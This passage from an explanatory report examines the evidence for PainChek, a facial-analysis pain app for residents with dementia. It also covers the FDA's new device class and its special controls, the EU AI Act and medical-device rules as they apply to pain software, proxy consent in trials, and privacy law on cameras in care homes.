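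The timing fits, and the app's scores could plausibly have led to more prescriptions. But the app was one part of a larger programme, and the team's regular medication reviews could have raised the figure without it. An increase in pain medication also doesn't show that residents were in less pain. Because the app's "severe" results were so often unconfirmed, some of the extra treatment could have gone to people who didn't need it.

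TSA also reports a 42% reduction in residents' falls and a 42% reduction in their stress and distress over the six months of the Scottish trial. These would be remarkable effects for a pain checklist, and TSA describes no comparison group. Homes that join an improvement project with their regulator are likely to make other changes at the same time, and falls can drop for reasons unrelated to pain.

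PainChek's *PCK Quarterly update* for investors reports fewer falls and lower use of both antipsychotic and pain-relieving drugs. In Reconnect, by contrast, regular pain relief more than doubled. Either change could be good for a resident, since the app might reveal untreated pain in one person and unnecessary tablets in another. But if a rise and a fall in pain relief both count as success, drug use can't show whether the app is working.

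A trial that randomly assigned homes to PainChek or a paper scale, with the same training for both, could separate the app's effect from that of paying more attention to pain. It would need to record what staff did after each score and how residents fared. Until then, estimates of the benefit depend on guesses. An Australian case study that Brett and Severn cite put the value of the app's health benefits at 1.4 billion dollars between 2018 and 2027, assuming it would cut the years lost to disability by 5% among people with dementia in moderate pain.

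## What American and European regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created its first category and rules for software like PainChek Adult when it authorised the app in October 2025. Similar software sold in the United States must now meet the same rules. The European Union has no rules specifically for pain software, but its medical-device law already applies, and most of the AI Act's requirements for such devices will take effect in August 2028.

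### How the FDA created a device class

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class II devices must meet "special controls" written for their type, and class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. According to the Federal Register (2026), any device not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts in class III automatically, whatever its risk. Most new devices avoid this with an application called a 510(k), which shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

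A new type of device has no existing equivalent, so its maker can instead file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to classify the device by its actual risk. If the FDA grants the request, later products of the same type can use the device as their comparator in a 510(k).

The FDA received PainChek's request on 11 December 2024 and granted it on 6 October 2025, creating a class II device type called "pain assessment software in non-communicative adults". In August 2026 the type was still not listed under *Neurological Diagnostic Devices* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The delay seems ordinary, because the agency took more than three years to codify a pain monitor for anaesthesia that it had classified in 2023.

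PainChek Adult is authorised only to help health professionals assess pain in non-verbal nursing home residents diagnosed with moderate to severe dementia. The users must be trained doctors, nurses, nursing assistants, clinical psychologists, or physical or occupational therapists. The app is available only on prescription and must not be the sole basis for a diagnosis.

The device type covers any conscious adult who cannot communicate their current pain, which is broader than the authorised use. It could include an awake patient with a breathing tube, but not a deeply sedated patient or a newborn. Innolitics' *Pain Assessment Software In Non-Communicative Adults*, a copy of the FDA's product-code entry, describes a device that uses facial recognition. The legal definition, however, refers only to software that combines information from "clinical pain domains", not to a face or a camera.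 A system that uses the face alone, like the one from Toronto and Regina, may therefore not fit the definition and could need its own De Novo request.

### Falsely high and falsely low scores

The FDA names two groups of risk. The device may fail or analyse its input incorrectly, and the user may make a mistake with the device or misread the result. Either can produce a score that is too high or too low.

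If the software mistakes a laugh for pain, or a carer ticks a pain sign that has another cause, the resident may get drugs she doesn't need. Strong painkillers can make a frail person drowsy, constipated and more likely to fall. Staff who believe they have found the cause of her distress may also stop looking for the real one, such as an infection.

A resident's pain can go untreated because dim light hides a frown from the software and makes the score too low, or because a nurse takes a total of 6 as proof that nothing hurts. The FDA does not rank either error, missing pain or detecting pain that isn't there, above the other. Moving the cut-off reduces one and increases the other, and the US trial suggests that PainChek tends to err towards missing pain.

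### The special controls

The developer must test the software under the conditions in which people will use it and on the kind of patients it is intended for. The tests must show accuracy and test-retest reliability against "a relevant clinical reference standard". Most of the evidence in the field does not meet the patient requirement, because it comes from shoulder patients, volunteers exposed to painful heat, and actors.

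PainChek's trial enrolled only people who had lived in their nursing home for at least 30 days, but the app's authorisation has no such limit. Staff know new arrivals least, which makes some of the app's items harder to score.

The company must also give the FDA a detailed technical description of the algorithm, its inputs and outputs, along with an analysis of what could go wrong. A usability study must show that the intended users can operate the device and interpret its result after reading only the instructions. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for PMD-200*, the review of the anaesthesia monitor, reports that 15 American anaesthesia staff made no errors in the usability test, but they had received training 45 minutes earlier.

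The remaining controls concern the labelling, which must include:

- the test methods and results, how the company selected patients, and who they were
- the population used to develop or train the algorithm
- groups for whom the device may work less well or has not been validated
- a statement that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic tool
- guidance on interpreting the result and the risks of misreading it

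The duty to disclose groups for which a device performs poorly or is untested is useful, but a company can meet it with an argument instead of a measurement. In its labelling, PainChek acknowledges that its trial population was less diverse than the United States, then concludes that core facial expressions of pain are consistent across racial groups. Even if that is true, the software may not detect those expressions equally well on dark skin. FaceReader, for example, failed on computer-generated Black faces.

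### What the controls leave open

The FDA does not specify which reference standard counts as relevant. It accepted the Abbey Pain Scale for PainChek, but a later company might choose PAINAD or another checklist. The choice could change the result, because observational scales can give very different estimates of how many patients are in pain, as they did in the London hospital study.

The controls also set no minimum accuracy. PainChek received its authorisation despite missing one of the four targets it had set in advance, so meeting all four was not required. Later products will have to show substantial equivalence to PainChek or to another device of the type, which probably makes PainChek's results the practical minimum. If so, about 69% agreement on mild pain could become acceptable without anyone having decided that it is good enough for residents.

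The Federal Register lists the FDA's controls for the anaesthesia monitor, which analyses signals from a finger sensor during surgery. These controls show what the agency could have required.

| Requirement | Pain software for non-communicative adults | Pain monitor under anaesthesia |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference | Yes | Yes |
| Test-retest reliability | Yes | Consistent output |
| Test data separate from training data | Not stated | Yes, for machine learning |
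| Types of pain covered | Not stated | Must evaluate |
| Reason for the chosen cut-off | Not stated | Must justify |
| Handling of poor or missing data | Not stated | Must describe and test |
| Warnings about conditions or drugs that could mask pain | Only as general limitations | Yes |
| Minimum accuracy | None | None |

The lack of a rule requiring separate test data is the most surprising gap, given how much leakage has inflated results in this field. It did not affect PainChek, whose trial enrolled new residents, but it could affect a later product if the developer reuses old recordings.

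Neither set of controls includes a numerical threshold, but the review of the anaesthesia monitor used several. The AUC, sensitivity and specificity each had to reach 0.85, with minimum lower bounds for the confidence intervals. The company also tested the monitor separately by sex, age, body weight and painkiller, but not by race. The evidence also included two randomised trials, in which patients whose fentanyl doses were guided by the monitor reported pain about 1.5 points lower after surgery than patients under standard care. Such evidence is easier to collect in surgery because staff know when the incision happens and patients can rate their pain when they wake. The special controls for PainChek's device type do not require a trial of this kind.

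They also do not require predictive values, the share of positive or negative results that are correct. The FDA requires these for some devices listed nearby in the eCFR, including software that helps diagnose autism in children. Predictive values are the most useful figures for a nurse, as PainChek's "severe" results showed, because they were often unconfirmed.

### Pain under the European AI Act

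The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses, and treats most others as high-risk. The Act's definition, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, covers AI systems that infer people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data.

Software that scores pain from a face probably does not count as an emotion recognition system under the EU AI Act. *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, excludes "physical states, such as pain or fatigue". Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but are not binding by themselves. This one is explicit, though, so a regulator would have little reason to depart from it.

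The exclusion of pain is hard to reconcile with the IASP's definition, which includes emotion. The Act's objections to emotion recognition also apply to pain recognition. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 44* lists limited reliability, lack of specificity, limited generalisability, and expressions that vary between cultures and even within one person. The heat experiments, the shoulder archive and the newborn recordings all showed some of these problems.

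There is a good practical case for the exclusion, though. Detecting pain has a medical purpose, unlike detecting a worker's boredom, and medical-device law already covers software with such a purpose.

Whether the exclusion applies depends on what a system is for. The Iranian recovery-room system ran a general emotion-recognition program alongside its pain detector. If a product reported fear or anger as well as pain, the exclusion would probably not cover the fear or anger reporting.

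### When medical-device law makes the software high-risk

Pain software can still be high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The article covers AI that is a product regulated by certain EU laws, including the Medical Devices Regulation, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. In that assessment, an independent organisation called a notified body checks that the device meets the requirements.

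Under Rule 11 of the EU Medical Devices Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so it needs certification by a notified body. Manufacturers certify most class I devices themselves, but a company would struggle to justify that class for an app that analyses a face and reports "severe pain", even if it argued that the app merely records a carer's observations.

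The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable training and test data, technical documentation, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. Neither the Act nor the FDA gives a figure for how accurate a system must be.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists the old and new dates.

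| AI system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A product already on sale before the high-risk rules apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company could therefore launch a pain app in July 2028 and keep selling it unchanged without meeting those rules. Retraining the face model might end the exemption, which gives the company a reason not to improve a weak model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

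The arrangement may change again. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that device law is already rigorous and that a second set of requirements adds paperwork and delays patients' access to new technology. The industry body and the European Parliament wanted the AI requirements to apply only through device law, but the Council's position prevailed. The Omnibus itself gives the opposing argument, that the AI Act addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. This argument has weight for pain software, because a good average result can hide poor detection in one group.

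The Omnibus also lets the European Commission waive AI Act requirements where device law gives equal protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), the Commission had already proposed moving medical devices to the part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. MedTech Europe is now pursuing its case in the revision of the device regulations.

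### Consent by proxy

A resident who cannot report pain usually cannot consent to being filmed either. In the US trial, a legally authorised representative had to sign the consent form for each resident. State law largely determines who can sign, often a relative or a court-appointed guardian. Residents with nobody to sign could not take part, so the trial provides no evidence about them.

For trials of medical devices in the EU, Article 64 of the Medical Devices Regulation also requires a representative's consent. Researchers must respect a refusal from a participant who can form an opinion. They must also show that people able to consent could not provide comparable data, and that they have scientific grounds to expect a direct benefit to the participant. That last condition would be hard to meet in a study that only records video. However, filming people only to train a model is usually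 not a device trial, and falls under data protection law and national research rules instead.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires researchers to ask a consultee, usually a relative or friend, what the person would have wanted. The consultee advises the researchers but cannot consent for the person, and the researchers must stop if the person appears to object. An objection could be easy to misread with PainChek because the app counts resisting care as a sign of pain. A resident who pushes the phone away may be in pain or may not want it near her face.

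### Cameras in care homes

The special controls for PainChek's device type do not cover privacy, and European data protection law still applies alongside the AI Act. A video that yields a pain score is health data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies. One exception covers care by professionals bound to secrecy, so a nursing home could use a three-second scan in ordinary care without the resident's explicit consent, subject to national law on treating people who lack capacity. A company wanting to keep the images to improve its software would need a separate justification.

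To check the software for bias, a developer has to record ethnicity and compare accuracy across ethnic groups. The Omnibus allows this as an exception, if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and requires the developer to delete the ethnicity data once the bias is corrected. This helps with testing one product, but it doesn't provide a basis for a lasting public test set.

A camera that runs all day is much harder to justify. A relative may be able to agree on behalf of one resident, but not for a roommate, a visitor or a night nurse. Under the GDPR, a home must assess the effect on people's rights before it starts monitoring that is likely to put those rights at high risk. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects care homes in England, has published guidance that advises providers to consider whether surveillance is necessary and whether something less intrusive would work.

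In the United States, federal rules give nursing-home residents a right to personal privacy. Some states, including Texas and Illinois, also let residents or their representatives install a camera in the resident's room if any roommates consent. These state laws are mainly meant for families worried about neglect. They do not settle what a home must do if it wants to install cameras itself and use software to score every face in the room.
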